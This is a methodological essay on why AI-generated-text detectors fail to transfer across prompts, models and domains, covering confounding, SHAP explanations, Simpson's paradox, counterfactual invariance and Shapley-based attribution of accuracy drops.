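Standard errors for paired data are an alternative. Ordinary robust standard errors use the squared residual of each pair. Aronow and colleagues add the products of residuals for every two pairs that share a member, so that failures which occur together increase the estimated uncertainty. In their simulations, the method became reliable at about 50 to 100 units, far more than four domains or seven models. Dekker and Krause point out that with few units the estimated variance can be zero or negative. These standard errors are more useful inside a permutation test, where Shi and Ding recommend dividing the coefficient by its standard error before shuffling. In large samples, this keeps the test valid when the two matrices are uncorrelated but not independent.

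Leaving out one condition at a time is simpler and perhaps more revealing. The analyst deletes a prompt's row and column, recalculates the correlation from the remaining five prompts, and repeats this for each prompt. In the three-condition example, deleting the failing condition leaves only perfect accuracies, so there is no failure left to explain. If the short-sentence correlation for Llama's reviews disappears without the 1-shot CoT prompt, the evidence for it depends on one unusual prompt. If it persists because prompts with intermediate counts of short sentences also show intermediate losses, the evidence for the hypothesis is stronger. For the cross-model results, it would make sense to leave out all three Qwen models together.

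Adding more conditions would help more than adding more texts. Aronow and colleagues give similar advice for data on countries observed over many years, where the number of countries matters most. Using 20 prompts with one model and one domain would require 20 detectors per architecture, compared with the 168 that Xia and colleagues trained. Each feature would then have to match 20 gaps instead of six.

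## How a feature can track failures without causing them

Suppose a larger study finds that passive voice correlates with detectors' accuracy, and that the correlation holds after relabelling and every other statistical check. The finding could still mislead, because passives could accompany the failures without affecting any detector's score.

### From the prompt to the accuracy

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For a detector, the prompt, the generating model and the domain affect the AI texts, and the domain also affects the human texts. Each text determines its score, and the scores, the threshold and the true labels together determine the accuracy. The training condition has an arrow to the detector's weights, which influence every later score.

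The measured share of passive verbs is on a side branch of this graph because the researcher's software calculates it from the text, while the detector takes the text itself as input, including its verb forms. A new prompt can change verb forms, vocabulary, sentence length and layout at once, so each may correlate with accuracy even if only one affects the detector's score.

Suppose a detector gives high scores to texts with stock transitions such as "moreover", and a new prompt asks the model to sound more human. The model drops the transitions and adds contractions. Contractions will then correlate with missed AI texts, even though they don't affect the score, because the prompt causes both the contractions and the misses. Comparisons between groups of writers have a similar problem. Several studies have found high false positive rates for non-native English writers, but as Park, Jeong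 and Kim point out in *Style as a Confound* (2026), the groups in such comparisons also differ in topic, domain and writing style.

Six prompts are far too few to adjust statistically for a common cause, because a regression on any five features will usually fit all six exactly and leave nothing for another feature to explain. Adjustment is also difficult in large collections. Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, simulated outcomes for newsgroup posts so that they knew the true effect, which was 2. The topic of the post was the confounder, and ignoring it produced an error of 0.153. Comparing only posts that matched on a large set of automatically learned features reduced the error to 0.036 but kept only 0.29 per cent of the treated posts. Matching on a smaller selection of those features kept 15 per cent, with a similar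 error. In real data the true effect is unknown, and no test can confirm that the measured features include every confounder.

### Detectors built on 30 features

Some detectors take only linguistic features as input, so the researcher knows which properties can affect the score. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained standard classifiers on 30 such features, including word count, pronoun ratio and number of paragraphs. They used two benchmarks, PAN and COLING. PAN consists of essays, news and fiction, while COLING is larger and includes material from Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific papers. The best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.97 on PAN and 0.80 on COLING. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the precision, which is the share of flagged texts that are AI-generated.

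Classifiers trained on PAN scored 0.67 to 0.77 on COLING. Much of the drop may come from the difficulty of COLING, though Pudasaini and colleagues describe it as a failure to generalise. A support vector machine (a standard type of classifier) scored 0.766 on COLING after training on PAN, and 0.768 after training on COLING itself. The loss from transfer is clearer on PAN, where the support vector machine scored 0.97 after training on PAN and 0.78 after training on COLING.

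F1 can also be fairly high when a detector is close to useless. In an error analysis of 10,000 COLING texts, the best COLING classifier wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts (74 per cent) as AI. Its F1 on all 10,000 texts works out at 0.81, while labelling every text as AI would have given 0.77.

Paragraph count was the most influential feature in that classifier, which tended to treat single-paragraph texts as AI-generated. But the software counts every line break as a new paragraph. The human texts that the classifier labelled correctly have medians of 17 paragraphs and 212 words, or roughly 12 words per paragraph, which suggests that many of the "paragraphs" are list entries or lines broken at a fixed width. If so, paragraph count is a proxy for something that nobody measured, such as the website or file format that the human texts came from. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors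 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a compatible result for a different detector on COLING, where internal features that respond to newline characters in technical text shift the detector's output towards "human".

Features can also change together because they all depend on text length. Human texts in COLING are on average 37 per cent as long as those in PAN. Their counts of common function words, punctuation marks and distinct four-word grammatical patterns are all between 34 and 36 per cent of the PAN figures. If length caused a failure, all of these counts would correlate with the failure.

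The dependence is less obvious for the compression ratio, the size of a text after gzip compression divided by its original size. Repetitive text compresses well, so Pudasaini and colleagues interpret the high average ratio of undetected AI texts (0.724) as a sign of diverse vocabulary or structure. However, a gzip file has 18 bytes of fixed overhead, which is a lot for a text of 14 words, the most common length among the undetected texts. The median ratio of the undetected texts, which a few tiny texts cannot distort, is only 0.557. Researchers can limit such problems when they build the dataset. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) paired each human answer with an AI answer within 20 per cent of its word count, because AI answers in its sources were systematically longer.

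### Changes in the human texts

A feature shift between domains can come from the human texts, though researchers tend to look for the cause in the AI texts. In PAN, pronouns make up 12.4 per cent of the words in human texts and 8.4 per cent in AI texts. In COLING, the figures are 7.4 and 7.1 per cent. The human share fell by 5 percentage points and the AI share by 1.3, probably because PAN's human texts include a lot of fiction. A detector that treats pronouns as a sign of a human author would flag more human texts as AI in COLING, and adding text from newer language models to its training data would not address the cause.

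The choice of units can determine whether the human or the AI texts seem to have changed more. Human texts contain more discourse markers (words such as "however") than AI texts in PAN, but fewer in COLING. By raw counts, 87 per cent of the shift in this difference comes from the human texts, which average 0.66 markers in PAN and 0.38 in COLING. But COLING texts are much shorter. Per thousand words, the human rate rises from about 1.0 to 1.5 and the AI rate from 0.9 to 2.3, so most of the change is in the AI texts.

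Human writing also changes over time within one domain. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) reports that "is" and "are" have gradually become rarer in scientific abstracts and attributes the trend to the influence of language models on human authors.

### Scores that move past a fixed threshold

A detector can become less accurate while separating the classes as well as before, if all its scores rise or all fall and the threshold stays the same. Morloher and colleagues give this explanation for the RoBERTa detector that missed about half of the AI news articles. Its scores still separated human from AI articles well, but too many AI articles scored below the default threshold of 0.5. A feature that changed between the training data and the news articles could correlate with those misses, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the detector had lost a cue it relied on.

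The spread of the scores matters as well as their average. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, analyse detectors whose score is an average over tokens, which is noisier for short passages. If human texts have the same mean score at every length, a threshold set at length n₀ gives this false positive rate at length n:

1 − Φ(z × √(n/n₀))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the number of standard deviations between the threshold and the human mean at length n₀. For a 5 per cent false positive rate at 200 tokens, z is 1.645, and the formula predicts 36 per cent at 10 tokens. Janga and Zhan measured 29 per cent for Binoculars. Its mean score for human text was the same at all lengths, but the scores of short texts varied enough for many more to cross the threshold. For a detector based on average log probability, the false positive rate fell to 1 per cent because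 short human texts had lower scores.

Giving each domain its own threshold shows how much of a loss comes from calibration. *READER* (2026) introduces a detector that outperformed existing ones by 20 to 40 percentage points when each existing detector used one threshold for all domains. When they used the best threshold for each domain, the lead shrank to between 5 and 15 points.

### Pooling groups with different relations

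As Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman explain in *Can you Trust the Trend?* (2018), a trend in pooled data can be the opposite of the trend in every subgroup. This is known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose a detector is tested on two sets of news articles and two sets of abstracts:

| Domain | Passive verbs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| News | 5% | 85% |
| News | 15% | 95% |
| Abstracts | 20% | 60% |
| Abstracts | 30% | 70% |

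In each domain, the set with more passives has the higher accuracy, but the correlation over all four sets is −0.57. The domain is a confounder because it affects both how many passives a set has and, through other properties of the texts, the accuracy. The right comparison is therefore between sets from the same domain.

Pooling can also hide a difference without reversing it. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) uses the term amalgamation paradox for an association that is stronger or weaker in the pooled data than in every subgroup. Pooled error rates can mislead in a similar way. When Janga and Zhan set one threshold for 50-token passages from three sources, the log-probability detector had an overall false positive rate of 4.9 per cent, but the rate was 13.2 per cent for Wikipedia and 0.8 per cent for news.

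### Causes that do not correlate

A feature can affect an outcome without being correlated with it. For example, a detector might flag a text if it contains passives or first-person pronouns, but not both. If all four combinations are equally common, the detector flags half the texts with passives and half the texts without them, so the correlation is zero. Yet adding or removing the passives would reverse the detector's decision on every text. The average treatment effect is also zero, because adding passives causes a flag in texts without pronouns and removes one in texts with pronouns, and the two kinds of text are equally common. The dependence appears only when the effect is measured separately for each kind.

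*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives a similar example using restaurant reviews. Half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation, as in "the pizza wasn't disappointing". As a result, neither the negation nor the adjective alone predicts a review's sentiment, although changing either one reverses it.

When several cues are each sufficient for a classification, each one can look weak because the others remain when it is removed. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of positive words on the sentiment of Kindle reviews in *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations*. The average effect was 0.547 when the other words included equal numbers of positive and negative ones, and 0.239 when they included three more positive than negative ones. An AI text with ten telltale phrases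 may likewise remain above the classifier's threshold after an editor removes any one of them.

A feature that doesn't vary also can't correlate with anything. Xia and colleagues deleted bullet points from all their AI texts, so we can't tell from their cross-prompt correlations how detectors respond to bullet points.

### What SHAP values explain

Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP to investigate why their classifiers fail. SHAP divides a classifier's output for one text among the input features. It starts from the average output over a set of reference texts, then switches the features one at a time to that text's values and records how the output changes. Each feature's SHAP value is the average change in output from switching that feature, taken over all possible orders of switching. The SHAP values add up to the difference between the text's output and the average.

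On PAN, the most influential feature was part-of-speech diversity, which measures how evenly a text uses nouns, verbs and other word classes. On COLING it was paragraph count, followed by the compression ratio. The researchers conclude that the classifiers generalise badly because they learn dataset-specific patterns. That may be right, but the SHAP values show only that two classifiers trained on different data depend on different inputs. The detailed error analysis covers a COLING classifier's mistakes on COLING, so it does not show which inputs caused errors when a classifier was tested on the other benchmark.

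The part-of-speech diversity values for PAN and COLING may not be comparable. The paper defines the feature as an entropy, and its average for human texts is 2.3 in PAN but 12.0 in COLING. An entropy of 12 bits would require about 4,000 word classes, while English taggers distinguish a few dozen. The researchers seem to have calculated the feature differently for the two datasets, which could have changed its rank and might also have contributed to the transfer failures.

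A feature can be important to a classifier's predictions without being responsible for a drop in its accuracy. Suppose a detector computes 2 × layout + voice and flags a text as AI-written if the total is positive. Layout is +1 for 80 per cent of AI texts, −1 for 80 per cent of human texts, and 0 for the rest. Voice is +1 for all AI texts and −1 for all human texts. The detector makes no errors. In a new domain, layout stays the same but voice has the opposite sign, so the detector misclassifies every text with a layout of 0 and its accuracy falls to 80 per cent. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, the average absolute SHAP value is 1.6 for layout and 1 for voice in both domains. Layout remains the more important feature, but the change in voice caused the entire drop. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) therefore modifies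 the SHAP calculation to simulate shifts in some of the features instead of their absence.

Even as explanations of predictions, SHAP values depend on how the calculation fills in the features it has not yet switched. One option is to draw their values from reference texts that resemble the current text in the features already switched. But then a feature that the classifier ignores can receive credit because it correlates with one that the classifier uses. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues for drawing the values from all reference texts, whether or not they resemble the current text, which corresponds to an intervention on the inputs. That creates impossible combinations, such as a text with 100 words of which 300 are different. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) criticises this approach because it makes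 the explanation depend on how the classifier behaves on inputs it will never receive.

### When authorship causes the style

Calling a feature "spurious" can mean several things. Eisenstein distinguishes uninformative features, which do not help predict the label by themselves, from features to which the label is invariant, which can be changed without changing the label. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" would not change the sentiment. The feature is informative even though the label is invariant to it. The balanced negations are the opposite case, because they are uninformative by themselves but changing them can change the label.

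These definitions suit labels that depend on the text, such as an annotator's judgement of its sentiment. Authorship, however, comes before the text and influences its style. Editing the passives out of an essay does not change who wrote it, so authorship is invariant to every stylistic feature, and a detector that was invariant to all of them would have almost nothing to use. Eisenstein notes that when labels cause the text, we have to ask instead whether the feature would have been different if the label had been different. Passive voice is a legitimate cue if a language model, given the same task as a human author, would have used it more or less often. If line breaks come from the website where someone collected the human texts, they are not a legitimate cue, since an AI text from the same website would have them too.

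*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) applies invariance to the classifier's output. Let X(z) be the text that would exist if some property Z, such as genre, had the value z. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. When the label causes the text, counterfactual invariance implies that the score is independent of Z among texts with the same label. A detector that is invariant to genre should give human-written lab reports and restaurant reviews the same distribution of scores, and so the same false positive rate. Researchers can check this without rewriting any texts, but passing the check does not prove invariance, because effects on individual texts can cancel out.

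Requiring a detector to give the same scores across genres would be a mistake unless human and AI texts are compared separately. If most of the lab reports in a dataset are human-written and most of the reviews are AI-generated, an accurate detector should score the reviews higher on average. Veitch and colleagues planted an irrelevant marker in common words in product reviews whose ratings influenced the text. They then compared training that penalised dependence on the marker overall with training that penalised it within each label. Changing the marker altered 1.4 per cent of predictions with the within-label penalty, and 2.8 per cent at best with the overall penalty.

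Invariance can also be too strict. Genre and authorship both affect how often a text uses the passive voice, so a detector that is invariant to genre cannot use the raw frequency of passives, even if AI models use fewer passives than people in every genre. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant classifier does not, in general, have the best worst-case performance, because it may discard information that is useful in every domain. They leave the analyst to judge which dependencies are spurious in a given application.

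In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) use two probabilities to separate irrelevant features from those that matter only in context. The probability of necessity is the chance that removing the feature would change the label, among cases that have both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among cases that have neither. In a film review, the director's name scores low on both. "Not" is often necessary for a contradiction between two sentences, but seldom sufficient.

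For detectors it makes sense to apply these probabilities to the verdict, since no stylistic edit changes the author. Let p₁ be the share of texts flagged with the feature and p₀ the share flagged without it. Cheng and colleagues derive formulas that hold if there is no confounding and the feature never lowers the chance of the outcome:

necessity = 1 − p₀/p₁

sufficiency = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)

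With p₁ = 0.9 and p₀ = 0.6, the average effect is 0.3 and the necessity is one third, so removing the feature would clear a third of the flagged texts that have it. The sufficiency is 0.75, so adding the feature would cause three quarters of the unflagged texts without it to be flagged. Someone disputing an accusation would care about necessity, while an author whose editor wants to add the feature would care about sufficiency.

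Many stylistic cues are probably more like "not" than like a director's name. A lack of passives might be suspicious in a lab report but normal in a restaurant review, so a good detector would have to consider voice and genre together. Joshi and colleagues tested a feature of this kind in a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another. Removing the word overlap between the two sentences from the model's internal representation greatly reduced accuracy on the difficult cases, while removing an irrelevant punctuation mark made little difference.

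## Three causal questions and how an accuracy drop is divided among causes

A feature that can change a detector's classification of a text may contribute little to a particular drop in accuracy, and changing that feature in the training data may not help. Explanations of detector failures often fail to distinguish these effects. Xia and colleagues write that verb usage in the training data "influences transfer", that some detectors are "highly sensitive" to shifts in language, and describe the difference between Llama's style and that of Qwen and Solar as "explaining this degradation". Each of these claims concerns a different causal question and needs its own experiment.

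### What each question holds fixed

The score question is whether changing a feature in a text would change the score an existing detector gives it. The detector stays the same, and so does the rest of the text as far as grammar allows. Researchers can answer this question by rewriting texts or, for speech, by altering recordings, as Rubio, Bello and colleagues did in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026).

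The recovery question is how much accuracy the detector would regain if the feature had the same distribution in the test data as in the training data. The detector stays the same here too, but the change applies to a whole collection of texts, and the answer is in percentage points.

The retraining question is whether changing the feature in the training data would produce a detector that transfers better. Answering it requires training a new detector with the same procedure and evaluating it on the same test data.

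The answers can easily differ. Suppose a detector flags Llama's 1-shot CoT reviews only because they have titles. Adding titles to the reviews from another prompt would raise their scores and restore the detection rate. If the developers instead remove the titles from the training data, the new detector has to learn some other difference between human and AI reviews. No experiment on the old detector can show whether that difference also exists under other prompts.

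Retraining can make a detector worse on some texts. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses this with a linear model that adds up the evidence from several cues, each weighted by its "salience". One cue, the core, predicts the label everywhere, and the others are shortcuts. The classifier is right when its margin, the total salience of the cues that point to the correct label minus that of the misleading ones, is positive. Suppose the core has a salience of 2 and two shortcuts, titles and short sentences, have 3 each. On texts where only the short sentences mislead, the margin is 2 + 3 − 3 = 2, so the detector is right. If it is then retrained on data in which titles occur at random, titles lose their weight. The margin on the same texts falls to 2 − 3 = −1, and the detector gets them wrong. On texts where both shortcuts mislead, the margin improves from −4 to −1.

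Alavi found the same pattern in a classifier of bird photographs that used the background and a watermark as shortcuts. Retraining with random backgrounds lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent. Retraining with random watermarks lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9 to 86.2 per cent. Both changes were still worth making, because accuracy on the worst group of pictures rose from 66.5 per cent to 93.4 with random backgrounds, 85.8 with random watermarks, and 98.2 with both.

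An experiment on a fixed classifier can also miss a cue that matters in training. When Alavi put eight redundant shortcuts into pictures of cats and dogs, changing one rarely reversed a prediction, because the other seven still supported the original answer. A test that counted reversed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs. Measuring the change in the underlying score revealed all eight, which is a good reason to record a detector's scores as well as its predicted labels.

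Results from training on edited texts have been mixed. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that such training can prevent a model from learning useful features that the editors did not change, and can strengthen spurious correlations already in the data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports no advantage over adding a similar amount of unedited data. Neither result rules out an effect of the edited features on the original models.

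### Effect times shift

A feature contributes to an accuracy drop only if it affects the detector's errors and its distribution differs between the two conditions. Suppose that a detector catches 95 per cent of AI texts without short sentences and 70 per cent of those with them, while passive voice has no effect. Between the training and test conditions, the share of AI texts with short sentences rises from 10 to 60 per cent. So does the share with passives. The detection rates are

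training: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5 per cent

test: 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80 per cent

The 12.5-point drop is the effect of short sentences (25 points) multiplied by their shift (0.5). For passives, the product is 0 × 0.5 = 0. Reducing passives in the test texts to 10 per cent would leave detection at 80 per cent, while doing the same with short sentences would restore it to 92.5 per cent. Yet both features shifted by the same amount, and if they shift together in every pair of conditions, their correlations with accuracy will be identical.

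A feature with a large effect also contributes nothing to the drop if its frequency doesn't shift between conditions. If titles cut detection by 40 points but are equally common in both conditions, they cause none of the drop.

These figures cover AI texts only. With equal numbers of human and AI texts and an unchanged false positive rate, overall accuracy falls by half as much, 6.25 points. If the human texts also gain short sentences, and these lower their scores too, the detector will flag fewer human texts by mistake and overall accuracy will fall by less.

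The size of a shift is also a poor guide to its importance in real data. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, studied a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70 per cent for patients in general and 53 per cent for patients with heart failure. The average of nearly every variable differed significantly between the two groups. But when the researchers estimated how well each variable's shift explained the change in accuracy, two diagnoses related to drugs and mental health stood out, and most other variables explained little or nothing.

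### Two features that cause errors only together

Multiplying effect by shift works as long as the effect of one feature does not depend on another. Suppose instead that the detector catches 70 per cent of AI texts that have both short sentences and passives, and 95 per cent of all other AI texts. The share of AI texts with each feature again rises from 10 to 60 per cent. The two features occur independently, so the share with both is the product of their separate shares.

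| Texts with short sentences | Texts with passives | Texts with both | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 94.75% |
| 60% | 10% | 6% | 93.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 6% | 93.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 86% |

The total drop is 8.75 points. If short sentences shift first, they lower accuracy by 1.25 points, and passives then lower it by another 7.5. If passives shift first, they account for 1.25 points and short sentences for 7.5. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it, averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders. Each feature therefore gets (1.25 + 7.5)/2 = 4.375 points.

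Splitting the drop equally gives each feature 4.375 points, which seems fair because the two play identical roles. The answer to the recovery question is 7.5 points for either feature, since reducing short sentences to 10 per cent in the test data would restore 7.5 of the 8.75 points, and so would reducing passives. The two recoveries add up to 15 points, more than the drop, because either change alone leaves only 1.25 points for the other to restore. Somebody who can change only one feature should therefore use the 7.5-point figure rather than the equal split.

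### How Shapley attribution works on real data

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses this averaging to divide the difference in a model's performance on two datasets among shifts in the data. The procedure resembles SHAP, except that SHAP divides a single prediction among the model's inputs.

The researchers start with a causal graph that shows the direct causes, or parents, of every variable. The probability of a complete case is then a product with one factor for each variable:

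P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = P(V₁ | parents of V₁) × … × P(Vₙ | parents of Vₙ)

Each factor is a mechanism, and any of them can differ between the training data (the source) and the new data (the target). Taking some mechanisms from the target and the rest from the source gives a mixed distribution, like the two middle rows of the table. The value of a set S of mechanisms is the change in performance when only those mechanisms shift:

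v(S) = performance with S from the target and the rest from the source − performance on the source

The attribution to a mechanism d is the average of v(S with d added) − v(S) over all orderings of the mechanisms, where S contains the mechanisms before d. The attributions add up to the total change in performance. A mechanism has an attribution of zero if it did not shift or if its shift makes no difference to this model. An attribution can have the opposite sign to the total, which means the shift partly offset the loss.

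Most of the mixed distributions do not exist as datasets, so Zhang and colleagues imitate them by importance weighting, which counts some source cases more heavily than others. In the example where only short sentences matter, AI texts with short sentences each get a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6, and the other AI texts each get 0.4/0.9 = 0.44. The weighted detection rate in the training condition is then 0.1 × 6 × 70 + 0.9 × 0.44 × 95, or about 80 per cent, the same as in the test condition.

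With many variables, the researchers can't read the weights from a table of shares, so they train classifiers to distinguish source cases from target cases and convert the predicted odds into weights. For a variable with parents, they divide the odds from a classifier that uses the variable and its parents by the odds from one that uses only the parents. This separates the change in the variable's own mechanism from changes inherited from its parents. The odds need no further correction if there are equal numbers of source and target cases.

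### Tests with known and partly known causes

In one of the experiments with a known answer, Zhang and colleagues used images of handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label, then changed how often colour and label agreed. For a network trained in the ordinary way, they attributed the entire loss of accuracy to that change. For a second network, trained to be insensitive to colour, the attribution was almost zero. Both networks faced the same shift, so the attributions differed because it affected each network differently.

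Another experiment used artificial photographs of faces from a generator with nine adjustable attributes, such as baldness and smiling. The researchers altered the mechanisms behind one to six of the attributes, divided the resulting change in a gender classifier's accuracy among the mechanisms, and checked whether the altered ones received the largest shares. The average score was 100 per cent with one alteration, 72 per cent with two, and between 85 and 93 per cent with three to six. High scores are easier to get by chance when many mechanisms are altered, because a random choice of six out of nine would find two thirds of the altered ones on average. However, a perfect score was not always possible, because some alterations did not affect the classifier.

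An image example made with the same generator parallels the one about short sentences and passives. Zhang and colleagues changed both how often people of each gender wore lipstick and how often people had their mouths slightly open. Accuracy fell by up to 6 per cent, and the researchers attributed the large majority of the loss to lipstick. In the source photographs, lipstick was closely associated with gender, while an open mouth was almost unrelated to it.

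In a more realistic case, the researchers trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care using records from the American Midwest, then applied it in the South. They had deliberately under-represented older patients in the Midwestern data, so they knew that age was one cause of the decline. The model's Brier score (the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) worsened by 0.0366, of which they attributed 0.0108, or 29.5 per cent, to age. They then added older Midwestern patients to the training data and trained a new model, which reduced the drop by 36.6 per cent.

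The 29.5 per cent attribution applies to a fixed model, while the 36.6 per cent reduction is the answer to the retraining question. The two figures are encouragingly close, but they did not have to be. The retrained model could respond differently to every variable, and adding patients increased the amount of training data as well as changing its age distribution.

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a model that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. Such a model can do worse at a new hospital because the scanners produce different images or because the specialists draw the reference outlines differently. The data covered 53 patients from four centres, and seven annotators drew the outlines. The researchers measured performance with the Dice score, which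 is 100 per cent when the model's outline matches the specialist's exactly and 0 when the two do not overlap.

When they trained the model on one annotator's outlines and tested it on another's, they attributed an average loss of 7.4 per cent to annotation and 1.6 per cent to the images. When they trained it on three centres and tested it on the fourth, they attributed 6.5 per cent to the images and 2.6 per cent to annotation. Both times, they attributed the larger share to the cause they intended to vary, but each of the four averages is smaller than its standard deviation.

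In the comparison of annotators, the attribution to images should have been close to zero, but on a different performance measure, F1, it was 5.8 per cent, against 12.8 per cent for annotation. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have labelled different cases or changed their habits over time. They acknowledge that they could not remove all confounding and recommend validating the attributions on synthetic data for which the correct attributions are known.

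### The need for a causal graph

The data alone do not determine how to divide a performance drop among its causes. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts Y from X. In one scenario Y causes X and the distribution of Y shifts, while in the other X causes Y and the distribution of X shifts. The model's error rises by the same amount in both, but the increase is due to the shift in Y in the first scenario and the shift in X in the second.

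Authorship clearly affects the style of the texts that AI-text detectors classify, but how stylistic features affect one another is much less clear. A prompt that asks for an informal tone may reduce passives directly, or it may make the model write about people instead of procedures, which then reduces passives. An analyst could avoid this problem by treating the whole text as one variable, as Zhang and colleagues do with tissue images from five hospitals. They attribute most of the accuracy drop to a shift in the images. An analyst who got the equivalent result for a detector would learn only that the texts had changed, which was already known.

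Using each feature's overall distribution instead of a graph can lead to serious errors. Feng and colleagues simulated two variables, where the first influenced the second, and shifted only the mechanism of the first. The second variable changed only because the first did, but existing methods that did not use the graph gave it more importance than the first. These methods calculated how much a separate shift in the second variable would affect performance, without checking whether one had happened. The feature shifts that Xia and colleagues calculated have the same limitation because they are differences in overall averages.

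### Overlap between the datasets

Importance weighting can make existing cases count for more, but it cannot create missing ones. If every AI text in the training condition has a title, reweighting those texts cannot show how the detector would do on untitled AI texts. Every combination of features that occurs in the target must also occur in the source, preferably more than a few times.

Reweighting quickly becomes difficult as the number of features grows. A standard approximation for the effective size of a weighted sample divides the number of texts by the average squared weight, when the weights average 1. For one feature that rises from 10 to 60 per cent, the average squared weight is 3.78, so 1,000 texts carry about as much information as 265 unweighted ones. With two independent features that shift this much, the effective size falls to 70, and with five it falls to about one.

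Zhang and colleagues measured the error of their estimates in a simulation with only two mechanisms, one of which had a true attribution of 0.169. With 1,000 cases, the mean squared error for that mechanism was 0.031, so the typical error was about 0.18, slightly more than the attribution. With 50,000 cases, the typical error was about 0.04. Each test set in the study by Xia and colleagues has about 1,000 human texts and 1,000 AI texts. The error depends on the data and on how the weights are estimated, but these results give little reason to expect accurate attribution to 80 features with test sets of that size.

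Overlap is also a problem when researchers estimate a feature's effect from unedited texts. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review, cites a proof that strict overlap disappears as the number of variables to adjust for grows. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, illustrate the extreme case by asking whether polite emails get faster replies. To compare emails that are otherwise alike, an analyst might adjust for the entire text. But the text determines whether the email is polite, so the probability of politeness given the text is always 0 or 1, and no polite email has a rude counterpart with the same text.

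Gui and Veitch's solution is to adjust for a learned summary of the text that keeps what matters for the outcome and discards what only indicates politeness. This gives a direct effect, which holds fixed the parts of the text that politeness and other properties, such as topic, jointly influence. They acknowledge that this is only one reasonable definition of the effect.

A summary that keeps too much of the text can still destroy overlap. In *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, Zhang and Cai (2025) simulated a single hidden confounder that gave every case a fair chance of having or lacking the treatment. The analyst could observe the confounder only through many sparse indicators, much as words indicate a topic. As the number of indicators grew, more of the estimated treatment probabilities fell below 0.03 or rose above 0.97, which makes the weights unstable. Zhang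 and Cai therefore adjust for only a small set of words. But leaving out words may omit a confounder, so the analyst has to balance the two risks.

### Features that cannot change separately

Shapley attribution also assumes that each mechanism can shift without changing the others. This is plausible for scanners and annotators, since a hospital can replace one without the other, but it is rarely true of linguistic features. Xia and colleagues count active and passive verbs as separate features, but rewriting a passive clause in the active changes both counts. The Gunning fog index, another of their features, is calculated partly from sentence length, so splitting long sentences lowers it. A mixed distribution with the target's sentence lengths and the source's fog index may describe texts that nobody could write.

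*ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with subgroup shares. The shares of texts with both features, only one, or neither must add up to 100 per cent, so raising one share means lowering others, and the attributions depend on which ones the analyst lowers. The paper instead uses conditional shares, such as the share of texts with short sentences and, among those, the share with passives. Each of these can change while the others stay the same.

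ShapShift does not require a causal graph. It divides a change in a model's average prediction among conditional shares and adds a term for the unexplained remainder. A detection rate is an average of verdicts on AI texts, so the same arithmetic applies. If, in the example where only short sentences matter, detection of texts with short sentences also falls from 70 to 60 per cent in the test condition, overall detection drops by 18.5 points, from 92.5 to 74 per cent. The increase in short sentences accounts for 15 of those points, and 3.5 remain unexplained.

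A small unexplained term does not show that the chosen features caused the drop. Bewley and colleagues applied the method to a model of 100 decision trees that predicts whether breast tumours are malignant. Each tree supplied a different set of subgroups, and the unexplained part of the shift ranged from 0.4 to 31.2 per cent. They selected the tree with 0.4 per cent because it explained the most of the shift, but other subgroups containing nearly the same cases would have explained about as much.

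Passive voice could pass this test without affecting the detector. Suppose that short sentences and passives always occur together in both datasets, and that the detection rate is 70 per cent for texts with passives and 95 per cent for texts without them. Reweighting the training texts to raise the share with passives from 10 to 60 per cent gives a detection rate of 80 per cent, which accounts for the entire drop of 12.5 points. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) describes a search for the features behind a shift that also reweights source data, testing one subset of features after another. No such search could tell the two features apart here, because neither dataset contains a text with only one of them. An editor could create such a text by splitting an article's long sentences without changing its verbs.

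## Rewriting texts to change one feature

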